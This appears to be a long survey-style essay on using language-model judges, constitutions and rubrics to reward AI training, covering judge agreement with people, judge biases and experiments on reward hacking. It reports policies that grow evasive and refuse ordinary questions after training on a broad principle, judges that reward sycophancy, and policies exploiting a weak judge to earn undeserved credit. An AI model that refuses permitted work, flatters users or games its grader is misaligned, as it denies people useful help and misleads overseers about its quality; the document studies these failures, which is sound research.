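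The policy trained on the broad principle alone became steadily less helpful. An appendix on over-training shows how its answers changed when it was asked whether it would choose immortality or limitless power. Before this training, it chose immortality, partly because it would then have time to acquire power too. After 100 steps it still chose immortality, but added that limitless power might be dangerous. After 250 steps it replied that it was just a digital assistant and could not answer questions about preferences. With further training it became more evasive, and many of its replies began "I am not designed to".

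Kundu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the missing helpfulness data. A chatbot that declines to answer expresses no desire for power, and the broad principles don't clearly penalise it for being useless. The judge compared pairs of replies to questions about AI motives, where the more modest reply would usually look better, even though a person might object that a useless assistant isn't what is best for humanity.

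Two measures of harm gave conflicting results for this policy. Crowd workers, who were told to penalise evasion, rated it lower as training went on. A language model trained to predict how harmful a conversation was rated it the least harmful of the three. Both results are reasonable given what was being measured, so whether the policy was reward hacking depends on whether the intended objective includes answering the question.

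### What a model's statements about itself can show

To check whether training had reduced the five traits, Kundu and colleagues asked each policy 65 questions that the original helpful chatbot had repeatedly answered badly. Both policies trained on the broad principle scored much better than the standard one. But the specific reward model scored the answers, and it had learned from the same 175-billion-parameter judge as the reward models used in training. If that judge mistakes a humble tone for a lack of ambition, a policy can improve on both the training reward and the test just by sounding humble. The crowd workers were a more independent check, but they rated helpfulness and harm, not the five traits.

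In another set of tests, Kundu and colleagues asked whether the chatbot would say a given sentence. The models trained on the broad principle answered "No" to almost everything, including "I believe we should welcome immigrants into our country". When they could answer at length, they explained that an AI system shouldn't take a position. Kundu and colleagues concluded that such yes-or-no questions were not very useful for these models. A "No" to a question about wanting power may likewise show only that the model has learned not to claim any wants.

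Even a clear and consistent statement is weak evidence of how a model will act. A model that denies wanting power could still keep access to a computer system after finishing the task that required it, and none of these tests gave a model such access. Kundu and colleagues ask whether removing the visible signs of a trait makes a system safer, and they expect the question to become more important as models learn to distinguish stated objectives from hidden ones. They still had practical reasons to study statements, because a model's written reasoning may guide its actions and models increasingly judge other models.

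Their main worry about the broad principle was that it leaves the interpretation to the AI, which they called "a potentially huge problem". What a model takes to be good for humanity depends in some complicated way on the text it learned from, so it reflects particular cultures and probably varies with language and period. They could not say whether the principle would reduce discrimination or perpetuate it. Barnett had welcomed people now being able to ask a model which outcomes are good, but relying on the model's answer has a drawback here. People can at least see from a long list of principles which value questions its writers answered, whereas "best for humanity" leaves those questions to a model that nobody can inspect well.

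### Broad and specific rules for robots

In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics into a machine because the laws "are in English". Language models have removed that obstacle. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) compared Asimov's laws with hundreds of other constitutions. They put each constitution in a model's prompt, without any training, then described a situation and an instruction and asked whether the instruction violated the constitution. They checked the answers against people's judgements of whether the instruction was undesirable.

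One test used situations based on hospital injury reports, such as standing on the edge of a chair to reach a shelf. The table shows how often the models agreed with people.

| Rules in the prompt | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov's three laws | 87.6% | 92.0% |
| None | 89.7% | 90.6% |
| "Best for humanity" | 91.1% | 91.3% |
| Best constitution generated by Gemini | 94.7% | 93.2% |

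The test covered only 319 instructions, so the advantage of "best for humanity" over no rules amounts to a handful of answers. The model without rules also answered a vaguer question, whether the instruction was undesirable. The broad rule clearly did not make the answers worse here, but it added little because the models were already good at recognizing what injures people.

The differences were larger when the researchers told Gemini to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution. On the full set of tests, Gemini's agreement with people fell from 83.6% to 33.6% when it had no rules. With a version of "best for humanity" that a language model had amended ten times to cover awkward cases, agreement fell from 86.2% to 65.4%. With a constitution of 128 rules and about 298,000 characters, it fell from 87.7% to 80.9%.

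Sermanet and colleagues explain this with the example of a rule against leaving a fenced area. A model can apply that rule correctly whatever its values, but it needs sound values of its own to apply "best for humanity". In normal use, a broad rule can work almost as well as a very long constitution because the model fills in what the rule leaves out. The experiment roughly measures how much depends on the model, but it probably overstates how well the long constitution works, because the prompt ordered the "bad" model to follow its rules strictly and a model with bad values might not.

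Specific rules can also fail. In a live demonstration, a model objected to cutting a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items. Another generated rule required a robot to avoid door handles unless an adult was supervising. Few people will check 298,000 characters of rules, but a constitution of 32 rules and about 12,500 characters performed nearly as well as the longest one, scoring 85.8% in normal use and 78.9% with good and bad reversed.

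### Why rubrics spread

Rubrics can be even more specific, because each question can have its own criteria. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) gives two reasons for using them in reinforcement learning. They make training possible when a question has no checkable answer, and they add information when it has one, because checking only the final answer ignores the reasoning that led to it. One project in the survey used code to grade questions with fixed answers and rubrics to grade open-ended ones, and the combination worked better than either alone. Another used rubrics to penalise spurious steps in mathematical arguments that reached the right answer.

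Gunjal and colleagues provided much of the early evidence in 2025. A language model wrote their criteria and sorted them into four kinds. Essential criteria cover facts and safety checks without which the answer is invalid, and important ones cover reasoning and completeness. Optional criteria cover style and extra depth, and pitfalls are common mistakes. For the kettle complaint, explaining how to get a replacement would be essential, and a friendly closing line would be optional.

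Rubrics improved on a plain rating by up to 31% on the medical test, but some of that gain may come from the reference answers behind the criteria, which give the judge expert content it otherwise lacks. The result supports giving the judge more information about each question, and only partly supports splitting a score into separate criteria. A model trained against a rubric can still learn to exploit it.

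### A constitution turned into adjustable criteria

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, combined the two approaches. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, each covering a single behaviour. Feedback that is too harsh and feedback that is too soft are separate criteria, for example, so that a developer can penalise both. In their experiments they used 89 of the criteria and worked with three open models, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS:

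1. The model writes several replies to each prompt.
2. The same model scores every reply on each criterion.
3. It also ranks the replies as a whole, guided by the constitution.
4. The researchers find the weights that best predict the rankings from the scores.
5. They change whichever weights they want to change, pick the highest-scoring reply to each new prompt, and train the model to imitate those replies.

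Step 4 shows what the judge rewarded. The constitution discourages sycophancy, which here means changing an assessment to suit the user's opinion. But the weight on sycophancy was positive in Gemma's rankings, so sycophantic replies tended to rank higher. It was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Telling a judge to follow a principle evidently doesn't guarantee that it will. If the researchers had fitted an ordinary reward model to Gemma's rankings, it could have learned the preference for sycophancy without anyone noticing.

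Because the weight on sycophancy was explicit, the researchers could make it negative. They then asked the trained models to rate the same text twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. A stronger penalty on sycophancy shrank the gap between the two ratings for all three models. The gap also shrank for arguments, even though the training had used poems and mathematical solutions. This is stronger evidence than a judge's opinion of whether a reply is sycophantic, because it compares two ratings from the model itself.

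The researchers also altered preference labels to favor job recommendations that followed gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed most of this bias on to the trained model, but those built from criteria passed on little. The relevant criterion measures whether a reply treats men and women differently, but not which group benefits, so the reward model had no direct way to learn the stereotype.

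Some conflicts between goals remain whatever the format. Giving more weight to fulfilling requests made the models more helpful, but also more willing to help with harmful requests. A constitution can include both helpfulness and safety, but someone still has to decide how to trade one off against the other.

A different language model graded how helpful, harmful or politically slanted the trained models were, so those results depend on its judgement. The training was also a weak test of the criteria, because the researchers only selected from a fixed pool of replies. Reinforcement learning runs for many rounds and could lead the policy to exploit weaknesses in the criteria. The researchers leave open whether the criteria would still work under those conditions.

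### Explaining the reasons

In January 2026, Anthropic published the constitution that Gaebler and colleagues broke into criteria. The constitution was a move away from lists. According to Fortune (2026), the company had previously used simple principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist reply, and now wanted to teach its models why they should act in certain ways. The document is 84 pages long, and Mor, Abend and colleagues point out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that its primary audience is Claude itself.

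In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic writes that it generally favours "good values and judgment over strict rules", and that it tries to explain the rules it does set. It wants Claude to understand most situations well enough to work out such rules for itself, and to find the best action in cases that a rule's writer would not have foreseen. It keeps some firm prohibitions, including one on helping with biological weapons. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the document both to create training text and to rank replies. The judge in 2022 also ranked replies, but training a model on text about its principles works differently.

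Instead of training a model on a judge's scores, developers can train it to predict such text. No judge scores the model during this training, so the model can't raise its score by fooling one. Developers still have to choose the text, and any mistaken idea of good behaviour in it could carry over to the model. With either method, a model trained on a narrow set of situations may learn what to do in those situations and little else.

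Anthropic hopes that explaining its reasons will reduce this risk. Fortune quotes a spokesperson as saying that models need to apply broad principles, rather than mechanically follow specific rules, to show good judgment in new situations. But Kundu and colleagues warned in 2023 that a model trained on a general principle may look reliably harmless and still fail in ways that nobody predicted.

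## Tests of judges on fixed answers

Developers can test a judge before they train anything on it:

1. They collect answers to the same questions, usually from several models.
2. People and the judge rate the answers separately. They may choose the better of two answers, give each one a score, or decide whether it meets a written criterion.
3. The developers count how often the verdicts match.

The answers never change, so developers can try a new judge or a new prompt on the same set and compare the results directly. Such a test costs far less than a training run and gives them an error rate for the judge they plan to use.

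### Reading an agreement rate

Suppose people find 90% of a shop's replies acceptable. A judge that accepts every reply agrees with them 90% of the time and never catches a bad one. Google gave a similar warning in its guidance on testing judges, which Lagonsin (2026) summarised in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. The guidance recommends measures that correct for chance, such as Cohen's kappa:

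κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the judge that accepts everything, observed and chance agreement are both 90%, so κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1.

People also disagree with one another, which limits how often any judge can agree with them. One person may prefer the reply that promises a new kettle while another finds it curt, and no verdict can match both. If two people choose the same answer 81% of the time and vote independently, a judge that always sides with the majority will match a randomly chosen person at most about 89% of the time. Agreement between people is therefore a better benchmark for a judge than a perfect score. A judge may even do better than another person, because a verdict close to the average opinion tends to match individuals more often than another individual's verdict does.

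*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first large tests of language models as judges. GPT-4 and 58 people, most of them graduate students, compared pairs of answers that six chatbots gave to 80 questions. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, where random choice would give 33%.

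GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from 70% when two chatbots were about equally good to nearly 100% when one was much better. Some of the chatbots were very weak, so many comparisons were easy. The replies compared in training come from a single policy and are probably closer in quality, so the 70% may be more relevant to training than the 85%. When people disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. People found it reasonable in 75% of those cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some of them had presumably made a mistake, but the explanation may also have persuaded people whose first choice was right.

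By 2025, many models could match people on at least some tasks. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges on 1,994 items that three people had each rated. Agreement between the people, measured by κ, averaged 0.801, and 27 of the judges met the study's standard for human-level agreement. Larger models weren't always better. An open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters reached a κ of 0.765, while the version with 120 billion reached 0.756.

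### Judges and physicians

HealthBench is a test made of health conversations, each with criteria that physicians wrote. Researchers can also use it to test a judge, by comparing the judge's verdicts on those criteria with physicians' verdicts. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, scored 0.698 on this comparison and physicians scored 0.672. The measure is macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to criteria that answers met and criteria they missed, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

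*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite order on 52 English cases, with physicians at 0.728 and judges at 0.667 to 0.674. In either direction, the gap is small compared with how much physicians disagree with each other. When two physicians checked the same 911 criteria in Japanese, they agreed on 75.6% (κ = 0.51), even though each criterion was a specific statement about one answer.

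A judge's score also depends on which cases researchers keep. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used votes from a website where clinicians write difficult cases and choose between two models' answers. At least two clinicians had voted on each of 1,325 pairs, and they were unanimous on 576. On the unanimous pairs, Gemma 4's κ with the clinicians was 0.58. On all 1,325 pairs, its κ with the most common verdict was 0.36, slightly above the 0.31 between a single clinician and the most common verdict among the others. Clinicians often disagreed with each other, and the κ between two clinicians on the same pair was only 0.22. A stronger model isn't necessarily a better judge. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's leading models of 2026, matched the unanimous verdicts 65.5% of the time, less often than any of the open models in the test.

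### Agreement depends on the concept

Judges do best when they can compare an answer with a key. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), people with a reference answer marked 300 answers right or wrong, and a judge matched their labels 92.67% of the time. In a 2023 test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to a mathematics question in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 when it first solved the problem and then received its own solution as a reference. In at least one case, the wrong answer had misled it on a problem it could solve when asked separately.

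Judges assess some aspects of quality better than others. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also had Gemma 4 and the clinicians compare answers on five separate criteria. The table gives κ for the pairs on which the clinicians had agreed overall.

| Criterion | Gemma 4 and one clinician | Two clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical soundness | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Fit to the setting and the question | 0.49 | 0.62 |
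| Appropriate confidence | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Clarity and completeness | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Safety | 0.20 | 0.31 |

The judge came close to the clinicians on three criteria but fell clearly short on fit and safety. Safety is one of the aims people most want judges to enforce, but even the clinicians agreed on it only a little. A single overall score would have hidden these differences between criteria. The researchers also had language models check their training data, and the models caught 3 of 6 factual errors and 1 of 4 hallucinations. These samples are tiny, but a judge that shares clinicians' preferences can evidently still miss false statements.

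Agreement was lowest on a task that requires a forecast. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built *TASTE*, a test of whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

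The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models scored close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the best on general tests of AI agents. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test can't rank the models reliably.

The human figure is rough too. Baig and colleagues estimated it by drawing a different researcher's score for each proposal. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The researchers' agreement was 53% before the discussion and rose to 68% afterwards when the team kept only the confident ratings. Some early disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal. A reader of *TASTE* doubted that the setup allowed enough resources for a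 considered opinion. Baig and colleagues also found some evidence that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, and Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that agreement between models drops sharply on subjective, open-ended tests. It also reports that the grading scale affects how closely judges match people, with the closest match on a scale from 0 to 5.

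### Order, length, tone and family

Random errors by a judge slow training, but a bias towards something the policy controls can steer training towards it. Some of the best-known biases of judges are therefore more dangerous than others.

The order of two answers can change a judge's verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges pairs of very similar answers in 2023, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time. An early Claude model did so 23.8% of the time, because it chose the first answer in three cases out of four. Recent judges do better when the answers differ more. In the clinicians' comparisons, swapping the order changed the verdicts of two open models, Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3.5, on at most 11% and 23% of pairs respectively. But a third judge, Muse-Glimmer, changed its verdict on up to 65% of questions when it compared certain models. The usual remedy is to ask the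 judge twice, once in each order, and count a reversal as a tie. A policy can't control where its reply appears, so if developers randomise the order, this bias mostly adds noise.

A policy controls the length of its replies. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and had GPT-4 lengthen each list with rephrased versions of its own items, which added no information. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude model preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. Length still matters in 2026. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues adjusted HealthBench scores by subtracting 1.47 points, out of 100, for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. One of the models they had trained on medical text improved from 39.4 to 49.3 while its answers grew from about 3,250 characters to 5,060. The adjustment reduced that gain from 10.0 points to 4.6, and turned another model's gain of 3.5 points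 into a loss of 3.3. The adjustment may remove too much, because a longer answer can cover more of what a patient needs to know, and most of the improvement was in completeness.

The effect of a confident tone is harder to quantify. According to Lagonsin, Google warns in its guidance that judges reward longer and more confident-sounding answers even when they are inaccurate, but doesn't say by how much. In the table, Gemma 4 agreed with a clinician on "appropriate confidence" about as well as two clinicians agreed with each other. This suggests that a judge can notice overconfidence when asked to look for it, but a confident tone may still affect its overall verdict.

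Judges may also prefer their own writing or that of related models. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers won about 10% more often when GPT-4 judged them than when people did, and the early Claude model favoured its own answers by 25%. But the judges also favoured some other models. The researchers couldn't tell whether the judges really preferred their own work, because it was hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

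The choice of judge can determine whether training appears to have made a model better or worse. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained a small model on answers written by an open OpenAI model, then compared it with the same model before this training. Qwen preferred the trained version 34% of the time, Gemma 4 51% and Muse-Glimmer 71%. Muse-Glimmer uses the same chat format as the OpenAI model, which might explain its preference, but the three judges also differ in many other ways.

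Judges can contradict themselves even without any of these biases. Wang, Song and colleagues found in *TrustJudge* that a judge may prefer an answer it scored lower, or prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Gupta and Joshi report that some judges also accept nearly empty answers.

### One rule at a time or all together

A judge can check the rules in a rubric or constitution one at a time or all together. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (November 2026), Liao, Nadeem and colleagues at Princeton tested whether the choice makes a difference, using six judges, 500 conversations and a simplified version of the 57 rules in OpenAI's published specification for its models.

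In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the assistant says that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. When Claude Haiku 5.5 checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, it found a violation. When it checked all 57 rules, it found none and wrote "I don't see major violations". Liao and colleagues describe another case on the project's website, in which an assistant tells someone who feels "a bit buzzed" to take over driving from a drunker friend. When another judge, GPT-OSS, saw only the rule about encouraging illegal behaviour, it judged that the advice did this. When it saw the whole list, it judged the advice safe.

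The researchers call a judge inconsistent on a conversation if its verdict on the whole list of rules differs from the strictest verdict it gives on any single rule. The judges were inconsistent in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57.

Part of this increase comes from the number of checks alone. If a judge wrongly found a violation in 2% of separate checks, and these errors were independent, 57 checks would produce at least one false alarm in about 68% of conversations. But the researchers also compared verdicts rule by rule, which avoids this problem. Depending on the judge, verdicts on 65% to 79% of the rules shifted by more than chance would explain, nearly always towards leniency. All six judges became more lenient about a rule against pursuing goals other than those the assistant was given.

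The lenient verdict may sometimes be the better one. Many of the largest shifts involved style rules such as "Be concise and conversational", and a reply can reasonably be long when another rule calls for thoroughness. Courts also read each provision of a statute in light of the rest, but the text or an established hierarchy usually determines which provision prevails, whereas a model judge settles such conflicts in its own reasoning. The result persisted when the researchers restored OpenAI's ranking of the rules.

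When told to give a verdict on every rule before the overall one, three of the judges became more consistent and two became less so. Training a judge for consistency helped, and so did rewriting the rules to spell out how they interact. Greater consistency doesn't show that a judge's verdicts are correct, because the judge could become consistent by being equally lenient in both cases. With rubrics, a developer who asks for all the verdicts on an answer at once, as Mahmoud and colleagues did, may get a more lenient reward than from separate checks. The effect should be smaller for a rubric with seven or eight criteria than for a list of 57 rules.

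### Nine judges, about two votes

If one judge makes mistakes, a developer might ask several and take the majority verdict, which works well when the judges' mistakes are independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how independent these mistakes are, using nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their majority label counted as correct.

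For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes that carry the same information is about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Nine judges would count as nine votes if they shared errors only by chance (φ = 0), and as one vote if they always made the same errors (φ = 1). Kohli measured a φ of 0.391, which gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the count above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

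The majority of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, while a majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On a second set of sentences, the majority was right 77.7% of the time and the best single judge 84.2%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Using different companies' models didn't help much, since the most strongly correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. Asking the judges to reason in writing made their errors more alike, and giving the better judges more weight recovered little of the lost accuracy.

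Some of these shared errors may come from ambiguous sentences, where the judges agree on one reading and most people choose another. Still, the judges counted as only 2.7 votes on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, and as 2.0 on a different task with definite right answers. Kohli estimates that ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 votes. The experiment didn't test judges that score long, open-ended answers, which may share more or fewer of their errors. But in the clinicians' comparisons, a majority vote of three judges agreed with clinicians slightly less often than Gemma 4 did alone.

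Google's guidance recommends having at least two models judge the same answers. Disagreement between them is a useful warning, but Kohli's results mean that agreement is much less reassuring than it seems. Likewise, a reference judge may confirm a false gain if it has the same blind spot as the judge used in training.

### Whose concept the judge applies

A judge that agrees with one group of people may not agree with another. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, with Japanese physicians checking the changes, because a translated criterion might still rely on American stages of high blood pressure, the wrong emergency number or a drug that Japanese doctors would replace with another. They then graded 18 models with both the translated and the adapted criteria. Among the criteria they had changed, 17.7% of the verdicts differed. Grading the same answers again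 without any change altered 7.3% of verdicts, so the adaptation had an effect well beyond the judge's own inconsistency.

Only about 14 of the 153 pairs among the 18 models changed order in the ranking, so someone could have used the translated test to choose a model without much harm. In training, however, each verdict rewards or penalises a particular answer, so a policy trained on the translated criteria would have lost reward for some advice that is correct in Japan.

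Sometimes the assumption is in a single word. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues asked four clinicians to review the prompts that would generate their training data. One prompt said to avoid "outdated" treatments, and the clinicians narrowed the instruction because the word could backfire for hospitals with few resources. A judge given the same word would also need some idea of which treatments count as outdated in which places.

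*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, by Johnson and colleagues (2026), examines the values that models bring to a text when nobody specifies any. The researchers asked a 2021 version of GPT-3 to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries, and where possible compared the results with surveys of values in different countries, such as the World Values Survey. GPT-3 recast Australia's gun policy as a threat to liberty, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a matter of immigration control. It distorted United Nations documents less, perhaps because their drafters had already negotiated wording that many countries could accept. This model had none of the later training that makes chatbots careful, and it was summarising rather than judging. The study therefore shows what the training text alone can contribute, but not how much of it remains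 in a judge of 2026.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers and criticizes alignment research for rarely defining values. Most of the papers use people's preferences as a stand-in for values, which can reduce a complicated idea that varies between cultures to a choice between two answers. Most tests of judges measure agreement on such choices. The review also warns that replacing human raters with language models could close off other ways for people to contest the values in a system.

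Legal scholars have long studied how people apply vague rules to cases that the drafters didn't foresee. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a language model to a court. A court starts from a rule and earlier cases, and a model starts from a prompt and the patterns in its training data, which serve as precedent. When several readings fit the earlier cases equally well, the court has to choose between them on grounds such as justice or policy.

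On this view, an instruction such as "prefer the fairer reply" gets much of its meaning from training data, and "best for humanity" gets even more. Caputo cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that rule-makers can neither foresee all the facts nor settle all their own aims in advance. A developer who writes a vague principle has both problems. A lawyer can look up the precedents that a court will probably rely on, but nobody can read through the training data and work out which passages will decide a verdict. Testing the judge on many cases shows only how it applies the principle in those cases.

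One reply is that human judges also disagree. Two clinicians had a κ of 0.22 on the same pair of answers, and safety researchers agreed with one another just 53% of the time before they talked. Human raters also come from particular countries and professions, so their judgments are already slanted before a developer replaces them with a model. A model is also easier to correct than people, since the developer can reword the prompt and grade everything again.

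The reply is a good argument against treating human ratings as neutral. But Kohli's estimate suggests that people differ from one another more than models do, and their disagreements can warn a developer that a concept is contested. A single model judge may apply one interpretation of the concept to every response in training without giving that warning.

### When the answers change

All these tests use answers collected beforehand, and a policy in training will write different ones. Even on fixed answers, a judge's accuracy varies with the model that wrote them. In the clinicians' comparisons, Gemma 4's κ with the most common verdict ranged from 0.27 on pairs that included an answer from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.45 on pairs that included one from one of the medical models. Only 3 of the 1,325 pairs included an answer from the new models that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues wanted to evaluate,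 so they had validated the judge almost entirely on other models' answers.

Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without reference answers that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. The stronger model's mistakes are probably more plausible. The judge also rejected 49.0% of correct answers on hard problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest. A judge may therefore become less accurate as the policy it grades improves during training, which helps explain why agreement scores predict training results poorly.

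A fixed set of answers is also unlikely to include rare tricks. The model that Lyu and colleagues studied produced 19 tricks in about 175,000 answers before training. At that rate, about nine in ten test sets of 1,000 answers would contain no tricks. A judge could agree with people on every answer in such a set and still accept a trick that the policy learns later.

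## Training runs in which a second judge checks the first

To test whether a judge stays reliable during training, researchers train a policy on its scores and have a reference judge score the same replies. If both scores rise, the policy has probably improved, but if only the training judge's score rises, it has probably learned to exploit that judge's mistakes.

### Where the design comes from

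The design goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. Gao is the same researcher who later wrote about trees and what people call trees. Asking people to rate replies throughout training would have been expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took their place, and the researchers treated its scores as the truth:

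1. The large reward model compares pairs of replies.
2. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learn from those comparisons.
3. A policy trains against one of the smaller models.
4. The large model scores the policy's replies along the way.

The small model is an imperfect copy of the large one, so any gap between their scores is an error that the policy can exploit. As training went on, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. The researchers fitted a curve to the large model's score:

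R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

R is the gain in the true score, and d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting model. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how differently two models choose their words. The constant α reflects how much early training helps, and β reflects how quickly exploitation reduces that benefit. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at about 1.8 when d is 4.5 and returns to zero when d is about 12. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks.

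The curve is now mainly of historical interest. It describes the reward models of 2022, and anyone using it has to refit α and β for each new setup. Researchers still use the design, now with language models as judges.

### A weak judge and a strong one

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues used this approach to study rubrics. They trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field they did two training runs with the same settings, one with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the other with GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that is more accurate but costs much more to run. The reference judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which graded with the same rubrics and prompt.

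Before training, the researchers compared both judges with the panel's majority verdict on the original model's answers.

| Training judge and field | Agrees with panel | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

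The paper calls the last two columns false positive and false negative rates, but each row adds up to 100% apart from rounding, so they are shares of all verdicts. In the formula 1 − a − b, a is instead the share of unmet criteria that the judge accepts, and b is the share of met criteria that it rejects. If the panel considered 30% of the medical criteria met, GPT-4o-mini would have accepted about 15% of the unmet criteria and rejected about 23% of the met ones, making 1 − a − b about 0.63, compared with 0.82 for GPT-OSS-120B. If the errors were random, both judges would train the policy in the right direction, but training with GPT-4o-mini would be slower.

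In the training runs with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward rose steeply in both medicine and science. The panel's score for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. In science, the panel's score rose from 0.30 to 0.35 and stopped improving after about 200 steps. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the training reward and the panel's score rose together.

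To see what the policy was learning, the researchers checked every 25 steps which criteria the training judge now accepted but had rejected at the previous check. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three members of the panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, the weaker training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The true share of undeserved credit is probably higher, because credit didn't count as undeserved if even one panel member would have allowed it.

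The share can also rise without more exploitation, because once a policy stops making real progress, fewer credits are new and the judge's random errors make up more of them. But random errors wouldn't keep raising the training reward after the panel's score had peaked. Larger policies had the same problem. With 14 or 32 billion parameters, the share in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

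HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, provided a separate check on the medical runs. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, improved from 21.4 to 29.3 out of 100 by step 200, then dropped to 27.7 by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9 and stayed near that score. The weak judge's run is reward hacking in the broad sense, but not under the stricter definition in *Correlated Proxies*, because the policy still ended better than it started.

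Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse, while judges with 92% or more improved it. Accuracy on fixed answers is therefore a rough guide to the result of training.

The panel may also be too similar to the strong judge to check it properly. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 for agreement with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers, where 100 is perfect. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about the same, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. If the judge and the panel share errors, a policy could exploit them without the panel's scores revealing it. The researchers also ran each setup only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

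### Three ways to earn an undeserved point

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge accepted a criterion and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 described in one sentence why each mistake happened, leaving out the subject matter, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. The kettle shop can supply an example of each:

- The judge accepts part of a requirement as the whole (36.0% of cases). The criterion asks for an apology and instructions for returning the kettle, and the reply only apologises.
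- The judge fills in something the reply never states (34.6%). The criterion asks the reply to say that the replacement is free. The reply promises a new kettle, and the judge assumes there is no charge.
- The judge accepts the right topic in place of the right claim (29.4%). The criterion asks for delivery within three days, and the reply talks about delivery in general.

The grading prompt already told the judge to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing, so the first type of mistake is hard to remove by instruction alone.

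GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, and those proportions hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes reflect general limits of checking rubrics rather than the weaknesses of one model. That may be right, but OpenAI made both judges and the models that described and sorted the mistakes, so a test with judges from other developers would be more convincing.

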